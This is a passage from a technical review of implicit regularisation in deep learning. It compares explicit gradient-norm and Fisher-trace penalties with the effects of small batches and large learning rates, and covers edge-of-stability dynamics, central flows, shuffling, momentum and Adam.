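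The penalty closed about half of that remainder at the original learning rate, and nearly all of it at double that rate. Doubling the rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, so larger steps seem to help only in combination with the penalty. But the penalty coefficient μ was set to η/4, so doubling the learning rate η also raised the peak μ from 0.1 to 0.2, and the stronger penalty alone may have produced the gain. A run with μ = 0.2 at the lower learning rate would separate the two explanations.

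These coefficients are also larger than a literal replacement would need. The formula for plain SGD gives μ = 0.025 at the baseline's peak learning rate of 0.1, although the comparison is inexact because the formula leaves out momentum.

Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed accuracy, which was 95.81% (standard deviation 0.18) with the penalty and 95.70% without it. Geiping and colleagues infer that the penalty closes the gap between the two methods rather than improving training in general. The result fits that reading, but the heavily tuned baseline may also be close to the best accuracy this network can reach, which would leave little room for any regulariser to improve it.

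With the same settings, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 reached 92.5% to 92.6% with clipping alone, and 96.1% to 96.2% with the penalty on blocks of 32 and the doubled learning rate. SGD reached 95.7% to 95.8%. The penalty therefore probably contributes more in these networks than in ResNet-18. VGG-16 needed a looser clipping threshold and reached 93.9%, half a point below SGD.

Random crops and flips still add noise to full-batch training, so the researchers also removed them. Without augmentation, penalised full-batch descent reached 89.2% accuracy, while SGD reached 84.3% at its original settings and 90.1% with a doubled learning rate. The researchers also built a fixed dataset with ten augmented copies of every image. A single penalised full-batch run on it reached 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for SGD on the same images. This is strong evidence that good generalisation does not require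 random sampling during training. These comparisons include no run with clipping alone, so they don't show how much of the accuracy depends on the penalty.

Training with the penalty took ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, and the penalty also required a second gradient computation. Geiping and colleagues recommend SGD for practical use.

### Penalising micro-batches within a large batch

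Novack and colleagues avoided unequal training lengths by giving every run 50,000 updates. They compared SGD at batch sizes of 128 and 5,120, and trained well past the point where the networks fitted all the training data. For the penalised runs, they split each large batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 and penalised a quantity averaged over the micro-batches. They tuned the learning rate and the penalty coefficient separately for each method.

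They tested four penalties, which differ in how they weight the network's outputs. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for one example is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters (the Jacobian), multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient-norm penalty uses this slope as it is. The Fisher-trace penalty uses the slope for labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions. Two Jacobian penalties ignore the loss and weight the outputs either equally or at random. Test accuracies for ResNet-18, in per cent, were:

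| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 | 93.7 |
| Large batches | 90.0 | 66.5 | 27.7 | 90.4 |
| Large, gradient norm | 92.0 | 70.2 | 37.8 | 92.8 |
| Large, Fisher trace | 91.8 | 71.2 | 40.3 | 93.7 |
| Large, Jacobian with equal weights | 90.4 | 66.0 | 22.9 | 91.8 |
| Large, Jacobian with random weights | 90.5 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 92.1 |

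Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The gradient-norm penalty closed between 72% and 85% of the gap on each dataset. The Fisher-trace penalty closed all of it on three datasets and about three-quarters on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalties closed up to half the gap on SVHN and up to a fifth on CIFAR-10, but did worse than no penalty on the other two, sometimes considerably. Making the outputs less sensitive to the parameters is therefore not enough to close the gap. Weighting by the loss seems to matter, perhaps because it concentrates the penalty on examples the network has not yet fitted.

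The pattern held for a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 78.2% with small batches and 73.9% with large ones. With large batches, the gradient-norm penalty raised accuracy to 77.6% and the Fisher trace penalty raised it to 79.1%. The pattern also held for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with momentum, weight decay and a decaying learning rate, although the gradient-norm penalty recovered only about 60% of the gap between small and large batches in that setting.

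The benefit shrank when Novack and colleagues penalised larger groups, as the variance term predicts. Besides the drop on CIFAR-100 described earlier, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 37.8% with groups of 128 to 32.0% with groups of 2,560. For VGG-11, accuracy fell from 76.9% with groups of 100 to 75.2% with groups of 1,000.

The strength of the penalty agrees less well with the theory. Their coefficient is μ itself, and for ResNet-18 they used 0.01 on all four datasets, whereas the small-batch learning rate of 0.1 implies 0.025. For VGG-11 they used 0.5, about 13 times the 0.0375 that its small-batch learning rate implies. Together with the factor of 8 on Fashion-MNIST, this suggests that the near-exact match Smith and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is not typical.

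One could also try to replace the extra motion of small-batch steps more directly. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) compares several small-batch steps with one large-batch step of the same total size. To second order, they differ by the squared small step size times a sum of products, each the Hessian of one small batch's loss times the gradient of another's. The paper proposes explicit regularisers based on averaging over the order of the small batches, and reports better test performance than small-batch training.

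### The Fisher-trace penalty

The Fisher-trace penalty comes from Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. The trace of the Fisher information matrix F, with ŷ for a sampled label, is

Tr(F) = average of ‖∇ℓ(x, ŷ)‖².

When labels are sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities, each example's gradient averages to zero. Suppose a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.8. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score is −0.2 if the sampled label is the first class, which happens 80% of the time, and 0.8 otherwise. The derivative's average is 0, and its average square is 0.16.

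For efficiency, Jastrzębski and colleagues penalise the squared norm of the average sampled gradient over a minibatch. Because the individual gradients average to zero and the labels are independent, its expected value is Tr(F)/B. This is purely a variance term, with no counterpart to ‖∇L‖². Large batches lack variance, which may be why penalising the Fisher trace worked so well in Novack and colleagues' experiments.

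Jastrzębski and colleagues tested it as a replacement for large learning rates. They trained image classifiers at learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one, which cost up to nine points of test accuracy, and then added either the Fisher-trace penalty or the ordinary minibatch gradient penalty. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network and data | Best rate, no penalty | Small rate, gradient norm | Small rate, Fisher trace |
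|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.7 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.1 | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 54.0 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |

Only the Tiny-ImageNet runs used augmentation. The Fisher-trace penalty beat the best learning rate in all five cases. Jastrzębski and colleagues describe the gradient-norm penalty as generally weaker and unable to close the gap fully, but it also beat the best learning rate in three of the five cases.

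In a smaller test of batch size, the small convolutional network reached 73.6% when trained with batches ten times larger and half the learning rate. Adding the Fisher-trace penalty raised this to 78.7%, above the 76.9% reached with small batches.

The later in training they switched the penalty on, the less of the gap it closed. They attribute the benefit to preventing a spike in Tr(F) during the first epochs, but the peak value does not fully account for the results. For VGG-11, the peak was 148 at the small learning rate, 65 with the Fisher-trace penalty and 59 with the gradient-norm penalty, yet the Fisher-trace penalty gave the higher accuracy of the two penalties.

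Another experiment suggests an explanation that does not depend on flat minima. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training images had random labels, the Fisher-trace penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. The penalty slowed learning more on the mislabelled examples, which had larger gradients than the correctly labelled ones. It also slowed learning on the correctly labelled examples, so the network had fitted only 80% of them by the end.

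### What a successful replacement shows about cause

When adding the penalty restores accuracy, the penalty is enough to produce the benefit of small batches and large steps. But small batches and large steps could still produce that benefit in another way, because quite different changes to training also restore accuracy.

Novack and colleagues demonstrate this with gradient grafting, which uses no penalty. It takes the direction of each step from the large-batch gradient and its length from the gradient of one micro-batch. On CIFAR-10 it brought ResNet-18 to 92.2%, almost level with small batches, even though the micro-batch gradient norms during training did not follow those of small-batch training. Steps of a fixed length did nearly as well. On CIFAR-100, grafting closed less than half the accuracy gap between large and small batches for ResNet-18. Novack and colleagues count CIFAR-100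 as a failure of the method, although VGG-16 reached 63.5% with grafting, compared with 55.9% with large batches and 64.3% with small ones.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found a similar case for learning rates. A penalty on the input gradient, which no theory of finite steps predicts, raised the wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 58.7%. That was higher than with either penalty in the table and well above the accuracy with the best learning rate.

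The way SGD draws its minibatches gives a more direct reason for doubt. The penalty on gradient variance appears in SGD's average path only when training visits every example once per epoch, so if this penalty explained SGD's advantage, drawing examples independently should lower accuracy. Geiping and colleagues measured 95.70% accuracy with both sampling methods. Independent draws also add more random motion, which might have compensated for the missing penalty, so the result does not rule out the explanation. But it shows that practical SGD can generalise equally well without the penalty in its average path.

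The firmest conclusion from the replacement experiments is that theories requiring minibatch noise are wrong, at least for image classifiers of this kind. The experiments also suggest that the useful part of the penalty is the variance term rather than the full-batch norm, since both Geiping and colleagues and Novack and colleagues got better results with smaller penalised groups.

### Recent work and language models

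*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports an advantage for small batches. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 85.5% accuracy with batches of 32 and 83.3% with batches of 2,048, though both runs fitted the training data perfectly. Some of this gap may come from the learning rates, since the ratio η/B was twice as large for batches of 32 as for batches of 128 to 512. Full-batch descent reached only 36.7% accuracy on the training images, but it took just 80 steps, one per epoch.

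*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compares sharpness with the gap between test and training loss. For a ResNet-20, raising the batch size from 32 to 8,192 increased the sharpness from 94 to 613 and the gap from 0.23 to 0.40. But in a comparison of optimisers on the same network, plain SGD reached the sharpest solutions and had the smallest gap. The gradient-norm penalty's success at large batch sizes is therefore weak evidence that it works by finding flatter minima.

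Small batches may give language models no generalisation advantage for a penalty to replace, because developers usually train these models on each piece of text only once or a few times. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained the transformer language model GPT-2-small on the web-text dataset C4. When they repeated the data over many epochs, small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than large ones. In a single pass, large batches had the lower loss after any given number of steps.

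They also enlarged the batch partway through single-pass runs. The loss dropped sharply and then followed a time-shifted version of the curve from a run that had used large batches from the start. The small-batch runs had apparently reached the same kind of solution, with more noise. Weight decay still helped in single-pass training, so regularisation can be useful there.

Small batches do better in comparisons at equal computation, because each step needs less work. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that both very small and very large batches hurt language models of 19 and 151 million parameters. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, repeated those experiments and traced the poor small-batch results to the Adam optimiser, whose usual setting averages squared gradients over too little text when batches are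 small. After correcting this, they found that batches as small as a single sequence matched or beat large ones for the same computation, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They attribute the benefit to easier optimisation, because small steps do not require such accurate predictions about distant parts of the loss surface.

None of these language-model studies adds a gradient penalty to large-batch training, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have published the full replacement test on transformers. The multi-epoch runs of Vyas and colleagues would be a natural place to try it, because small batches did have an advantage there.

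## Where the explicit and implicit penalties differ

The replacement experiments assume that training with learning rate η gives the same result as gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², so an explicit penalty can replace finite steps. This equivalence requires small steps, training that stays away from instability, individual runs that resemble the average run, and plain gradient descent as the optimiser. Ordinary training often violates all four conditions.

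### Steps that are not small

A quadratic loss, L = ½λθ², allows an exact comparison of gradient descent with gradient flow. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ, the distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ. Over time η, gradient flow multiplies θ by e^(−ηλ) on the original loss and by e^(−ηλ(1 + ηλ/2)) on the modified loss.

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Flow of L | Flow of the modified loss |
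|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.150 | 0.025 |

The modified loss is very accurate at ηλ = 0.1. At ηλ = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, while the modified flow still has 22% of the distance to go after the same time. At ηλ = 1.9, each step of gradient descent overshoots the minimum and reduces the distance to it by only a tenth. Gradient descent therefore takes 44 steps to get within 1% of the starting distance. The modified flow takes the time of about 1.2 steps and the original flow about 2.4, so the correction makes the predicted speed less accurate.

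No other penalty coefficient lets the flow cross the minimum, because its velocity there is zero. A penalty of strength μ gives the factor e^(−ηλ(1 + 2μλ)), which is positive for every μ, so θ never changes sign. Adding further terms of the series doesn't change this. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that on a quadratic loss with a minimum, the flow from any truncated series always lowers the loss, even when ηλ exceeds 2 and gradient descent diverges.

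An explicit penalty behaves differently in real training because the optimiser also takes finite steps on the penalised loss. For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ(1 + 2μλ). With μ = η/4 and ηλ = 1, this factor is −0.5, so the penalty makes training overshoot a minimum that plain gradient descent would reach exactly in one step.

The implicit penalty's coefficient, η/4, also has a limit that an explicit penalty's does not. Plain gradient descent starts to oscillate along a direction of curvature λ when η exceeds 1/λ, so without oscillation the coefficient is at most 1/(4λ). At that value, the implicit penalty strengthens the gradient in that direction by half.

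The result for SGD needs a stricter condition because it covers a whole epoch of m steps. Beneventano writes the full-batch part of the movement over an epoch as a series in c = mη:

−c∇L + (c²/2)H∇L − (c³/6)H²∇L + …

In a direction of curvature λ, the second and third terms of the series are cλ/2 and (cλ)²/6 times the size of the first. In the main experiment of Smith and colleagues, c was about 24, so at a curvature of 1 these ratios are 12 and 96. The third term is then larger than the second, so truncating the series after the second term is not justified. Smaller batches need not increase c, because c = Nη/B and the linear scaling rule keeps η/B fixed, but c then grows with the number of training examples N.

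### The edge of stability

Full-batch training usually doesn't stay where ηλ is small, as the small-step formula assumes. The sharpness tends to rise to the edge of stability, at 2/η, and theory has not yet explained why. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run, in which they trained a small vision transformer with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and the loss rose. Before training could diverge, the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillation died down. This cycle repeated, while the loss fell over the long run.

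Rosca and colleagues replace the gradient-norm term with the full series of corrections for a quadratic loss. Their principal flow multiplies the gradient in a direction of curvature λ by −ln(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ), which is complex when ηλ exceeds 1. With ηλ = 1.9 and the minimum at 0, a parameter that starts at 1 reaches 0.95i after half a step and −0.9 after a full step, so it goes around the minimum through the complex plane. On a small regression network, the principal flow followed gradient descent more closely than the other flows over a few steps, but its error accumulated when the sharpness was above 2/η.

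The principal flow leaves out the terms with third derivatives of the loss, and these are what stop the oscillation from growing. Let θ̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. At a displacement x along u, the gradient is

∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S + …

The term xSu changes sign with x and drives the oscillation. The term (x²/2)∇S does not change sign with x, so every step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, and larger oscillations move them further. The gradient-norm penalty cannot produce this effect, because ∇S contains third derivatives of the loss and the penalty's gradient, 2H∇L, contains only first and second derivatives.

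Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillation to get what they call the central flow. With one direction at the edge, it is

dθ/dt = −[∇L + (σ²/2)∇S], where σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

Here σ² is the variance of the oscillation, and at the edge of stability it takes the one value that holds the sharpness at 2/η. Below the edge, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. The extra term penalises sharpness instead of the gradient norm, and its strength depends on how fast the sharpness would otherwise rise. When several directions are at the edge, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

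An example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes the contrast concrete. The loss is

L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y).

One example is a two-parameter loss with a valley close to the line x = 0, where the sharpness on the valley floor is about y. The floor slopes down towards larger y, so gradient flow keeps moving to sharper points. The gradient-norm penalty barely affects this, because the slope along the floor is about 0.01 everywhere, so the penalty is nearly constant there. Gradient descent with η = 0.3, however, stops moving towards larger y near y = 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 and oscillates in x. The central flow predicts that these oscillations have variance σ² = 0.02, a typical displacement of 0.14, because σ²/2 then cancels the slope of 0.01.

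Gradient norms measured at the edge of stability can mislead for the same reason. With a displacement of 0.14, the gradient norm at the iterates is about 0.94, nearly a hundred times the slope of the floor. In general, the oscillation adds 4σ²/η² to the average squared gradient norm.

### Tests of the modified loss and the central flow

Cohen and colleagues tested the modified-loss flow and the central flow on a convolutional network trained with squared error on 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes, with η = 0.01. While the sharpness was below 200, the modified-loss flow followed gradient descent more closely than plain gradient flow did, but the improvement was small because plain gradient flow was already accurate. Once training reached the edge of stability, these two flows moved far from gradient descent, while the central flow stayed close. Most of the difference between gradient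 descent and gradient flow therefore arose at the edge of stability, where the gradient-norm term does not describe it.

The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curves of other small networks, including transformers and a recurrent network. Its derivation is heuristic and covers only full-batch training of networks with smooth activation functions. The flow can apply the wrong strength of sharpness penalty when third derivatives don't describe the loss well enough. Cohen and colleagues start the flow after 10 to 15 ordinary steps. They suggest that the gradient-norm term might improve accuracy during those first steps, when gradients are large, but expect it to have little effect in the long run.

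They also found a confounder in the experiments that replace large steps with an explicit penalty, which is that the penalty also lowers the sharpness at the edge of stability. When they kept η at 0.01 and added a penalty with μ = 0.01, as one might to imitate η = 0.04, the sharpness levelled off near 78 instead of 200, as the stability limit of the penalised loss predicts. A real learning rate of 0.04 has a limit of 50. The penalty's effect on sharpness could explain the accuracy gains of Geiping and colleagues without any role for the implicit gradient-norm term.

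The better results with smaller penalised groups don't rule this out. Near a perfect fit, a penalty on group gradients adds 2μ times the average of Hₖ² to the Hessian, where Hₖ is the Hessian of group k. That average is at least as large as H² in every direction, so penalising small groups should lower the sharpness limit further than penalising the full batch. A direct test would be to train on the penalised loss with steps small enough to follow its gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues expect that the penalty would then not improve test accuracy, but they have not run this experiment.

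### New models of the edge in 2026

Berthier derives the central flow as a limit of gradient descent in which the valley becomes very sharp compared with the slope along its floor. If the ratio is 10,000, the oscillation changes sign at every step, the cycles of rising and falling sharpness take on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the valley on the order of 10,000. The central flow averages over the two faster motions. Berthier calls the derivation formal rather than rigorous, and has to assume that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. In some artificial examples, the sharpness exceeds 2/η and the central flow fails.

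Other models keep the oscillation. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and length. If δ is half the length, δ² changes at a rate of (η²S²/2 − 2)δ² per step, so the rod grows when the sharpness S is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. *Edge Flow* (2026) also gives the oscillation its own equation. It reproduces how sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds sharpness at 2/η. But on a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent.

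Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both kinds of model from a single function of two points:

L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η).

Setting the function's derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), a gradient descent step from θ to θ′. Setting its derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives a step back from θ′ to θ. The critical points are therefore the fixed points of gradient descent and the pairs of points it alternates between indefinitely. Regis and Chewi extend the approach to momentum and Adam, and their flows followed the real optimisers into the edge of stability. None of these models needs a gradient-norm term in that regime.

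### The average over batch orders

Single runs of SGD vary around the mean that the modified loss describes. Reversing the minibatch order in every second epoch, as Smith and colleagues suggest, reduces this variation. Suppose SGD runs for two epochs on the earlier losses ℓ₁ = (3/2)(θ + 1/3)² and ℓ₂ = ½(θ − 1)², starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1 and one example per minibatch. If both epochs use the same order, training ends at 0.016 or −0.049, depending on the order. If the second epoch reverses the first, it ends at −0.024 or −0.009. The mean is −0.016 in both cases, but the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 0.065 to 0.015. *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) proves that pairing each order with its reverse makes training less sensitive to the order.

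Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, models individual runs. The usual stochastic differential equation adds fresh noise forever, as if new data kept arriving. With a fixed training set, every epoch uses the same examples, so the noise adds up to the same total each time, and the order of the examples affects only the path to that total. Perko proves that if the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate decays, the modelled run converges to a point determined by this total. For linear regression, that point has the same mean and covariance as the ordinary least-squares fit. But the model assumes the noise is equally strong at all parameter values, so the gradient variance is constant and cannot act as a penalty.

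*Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to make the bias from shuffling easier to analyse.

The mean also differs from the simple formula when c = mη is large. In Beneventano's analysis, the weight on the gradient variance depends on the direction in which the parameters move and the direction in which the gradients vary. The weight is c/4 if both directions are flat and about 1/(2λ) if one of them has a large curvature λ. With c = 24 and λ = 10, these weights are 6 and 0.05. By contrast, an explicit minibatch penalty applies the same coefficient in every direction.

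The variance term can also push the average path off a saddle, because its gradient, unlike that of the full-batch penalty, need not be zero there. Beneventano suggests that shuffling may explain why the sharpness in SGD often stops rising before it reaches 2/η. His argument requires at least two directions of high curvature in which the examples' gradients disagree, and it predicts that SGD departs from the full-batch path earlier when η/B is larger.

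### Momentum, RMSProp and Adam

Most networks train with an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. Heavy-ball momentum adds β times the previous step to each new one. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, restate the result of backward error analysis for this method, which corresponds to an implicit penalty with

μ = η(1 + β)/[4(1 − β)²].

With β = 0.9 this is 47.5η, or 190 times the value without momentum. Part of the increase arises because momentum makes the effective learning rate ten times larger, but at an equal effective rate the penalty is still 19 times stronger. Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that the gradient-norm term matters with momentum even if it is negligible without it.

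However, the formula applies to a much narrower range of curvatures with momentum. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, heavy-ball momentum starts to oscillate when ηλ exceeds (1 − √β)², which is about 0.0026 for β = 0.9, compared with 1 for plain gradient descent. At η = 0.1, oscillation therefore starts at a curvature of about 0.026, so the large coefficient is a guide only in very flat directions.

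Adam keeps a running average of gradients, with decay rate β, and one of squared gradients, with decay rate ρ. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so each parameter moves by roughly η per step whatever the size of its gradient. RMSProp is the same method with β = 0. Cattaneo and colleagues found that the correction to the loss then involves the one-norm ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. When the gradients are large compared with the small constant that prevents division by zero, the corrected loss is

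L + η[β/(1 − β) − ρ/(1 − ρ)] · ‖∇L‖₁.

Each parameter moves down the slope of this corrected loss, with the slope divided by the size of the parameter's own loss gradient. The fractions β/(1 − β) and ρ/(1 − ρ) are the average ages, in steps, of the gradients in the two running averages. When gradients are shrinking, an outdated average of squared gradients is too large, so Adam takes smaller steps and the gradients shrink more slowly. An outdated average of the gradients themselves has the opposite effect.

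| Optimiser | Term | Coefficient with β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ‖∇L‖² | 0.25η |
| Heavy-ball momentum | ‖∇L‖² | 47.5η |
| RMSProp | ‖∇L‖₁ | −999η |
| Adam | ‖∇L‖₁ | −990η |

Because the sign is negative, Adam's correction usually works against reducing the gradient norm. It is a penalty only if β exceeds ρ, which is unusual, or if the gradients are tiny compared with the constant in the denominator. In the second case, the correction again contains the squared norm with a positive coefficient. Lowering ρ to 0.95 brings Adam's coefficient to −10η.

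Cattaneo and colleagues trained residual networks, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Test accuracy was lower where the theory predicted a stronger push against small gradients. This fits the theory, but changing β and ρ also changes the stability of Adam, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the one-norm term. The expansion's first correction is also accurate only if the gradients change little over the period Adam averages. With ρ = 0.999, the squared gradients are 999 steps old on average.

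Adaptive optimisers have their own edge of stability, and the same optimiser can work against small gradients while it is stable but favour flat regions once it oscillates. Cohen and colleagues show that RMSProp's oscillations steer it towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When the learning rate is large and the running average adapts quickly, their flow contains the curvature penalty (η²/4) tr P, where P is the diagonal matrix with the smallest trace for which 2P − H has no negative eigenvalues.

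### Estimating an implicit regulariser from trained weights

If no formula gives the penalty for a training method, one can try to infer it from the trained weights. Rudoler and colleagues treat these weights as the minimum of L + R for an unknown regulariser R. At such a minimum ∇R = −∇L, so they choose a family of candidate regularisers and fit its coefficients to the loss gradient that remains after training. The method recovered known penalties on the size of the weights fairly accurately, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong.

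Rudoler and colleagues warn that a penalty that reproduces a model's trained weights is not necessarily the true implicit regulariser. In their example, early stopping in linear regression, theory gives the equivalent penalty exactly, as a quadratic function of the weights with a full matrix of coefficients. A single trained model provides only as many equations as it has weights, too few to determine the matrix, so they fitted a diagonal matrix instead. It differed from the true one, yet training to convergence with it gave the same weights as early stopping. To recover the true matrix, they had to combine models trained on different datasets.

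Candidate penalties with similar gradients are also hard to tell apart. When ∇L lies along an eigenvector of the Hessian H, the gradient of the gradient-norm penalty, which is proportional to H∇L, is a multiple of ∇L. A single update then looks the same under the penalty as under a larger learning rate. The MNIST experiment that recovered the coefficient η/4 avoids part of this difficulty because it fixed the form of the penalty in advance and used a known learning rate.

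In linear models, dropout, which switches off random units during training, acts much like a penalty on squared weights. In deep networks on MNIST, however, such a penalty explained only a small share of the remaining loss gradient. Retraining with the fitted penalty in place of dropout did not restore the original test performance.

### The two penalties side by side

The table compares a full-strength explicit penalty with the implicit penalty of plain gradient descent and SGD. The learning-rate schedule makes the two differ as early as warmup, when the implicit coefficient starts near zero but the explicit penalty is already at full strength. Using the full explicit penalty during warmup was harmful in some transformers trained with Adam.

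| | Explicit penalty | Implicit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the squared norm | Any μ the user chooses | η/4 |
| Upper limit | No fixed limit, but a saddle can become a minimum once μ exceeds 1/(2a), where −a is its downhill curvature | 1/(4λ) at sharpness λ, because larger steps oscillate |
| Gradients penalised | Full-batch, minibatch, small-group or per-example | Full-batch, plus the variance between minibatches if SGD visits each example once per epoch |
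| Cost per step | About two ordinary gradients with a forward difference, more with double backpropagation | Nothing beyond the ordinary gradient |
| Stability | Lowers the sharpness limit below 2/η | Leaves the limit at 2/η, and the formula fails before training reaches it |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant unless the user ties μ to η | Rises and falls with η |
| At an interpolating minimum | Zero, but the full-batch penalty raises each curvature from λ to λ(1 + 2μλ), so finite steps can leave minima that were stable before | Zero, and finite steps leave only minima with sharpness above 2/η |
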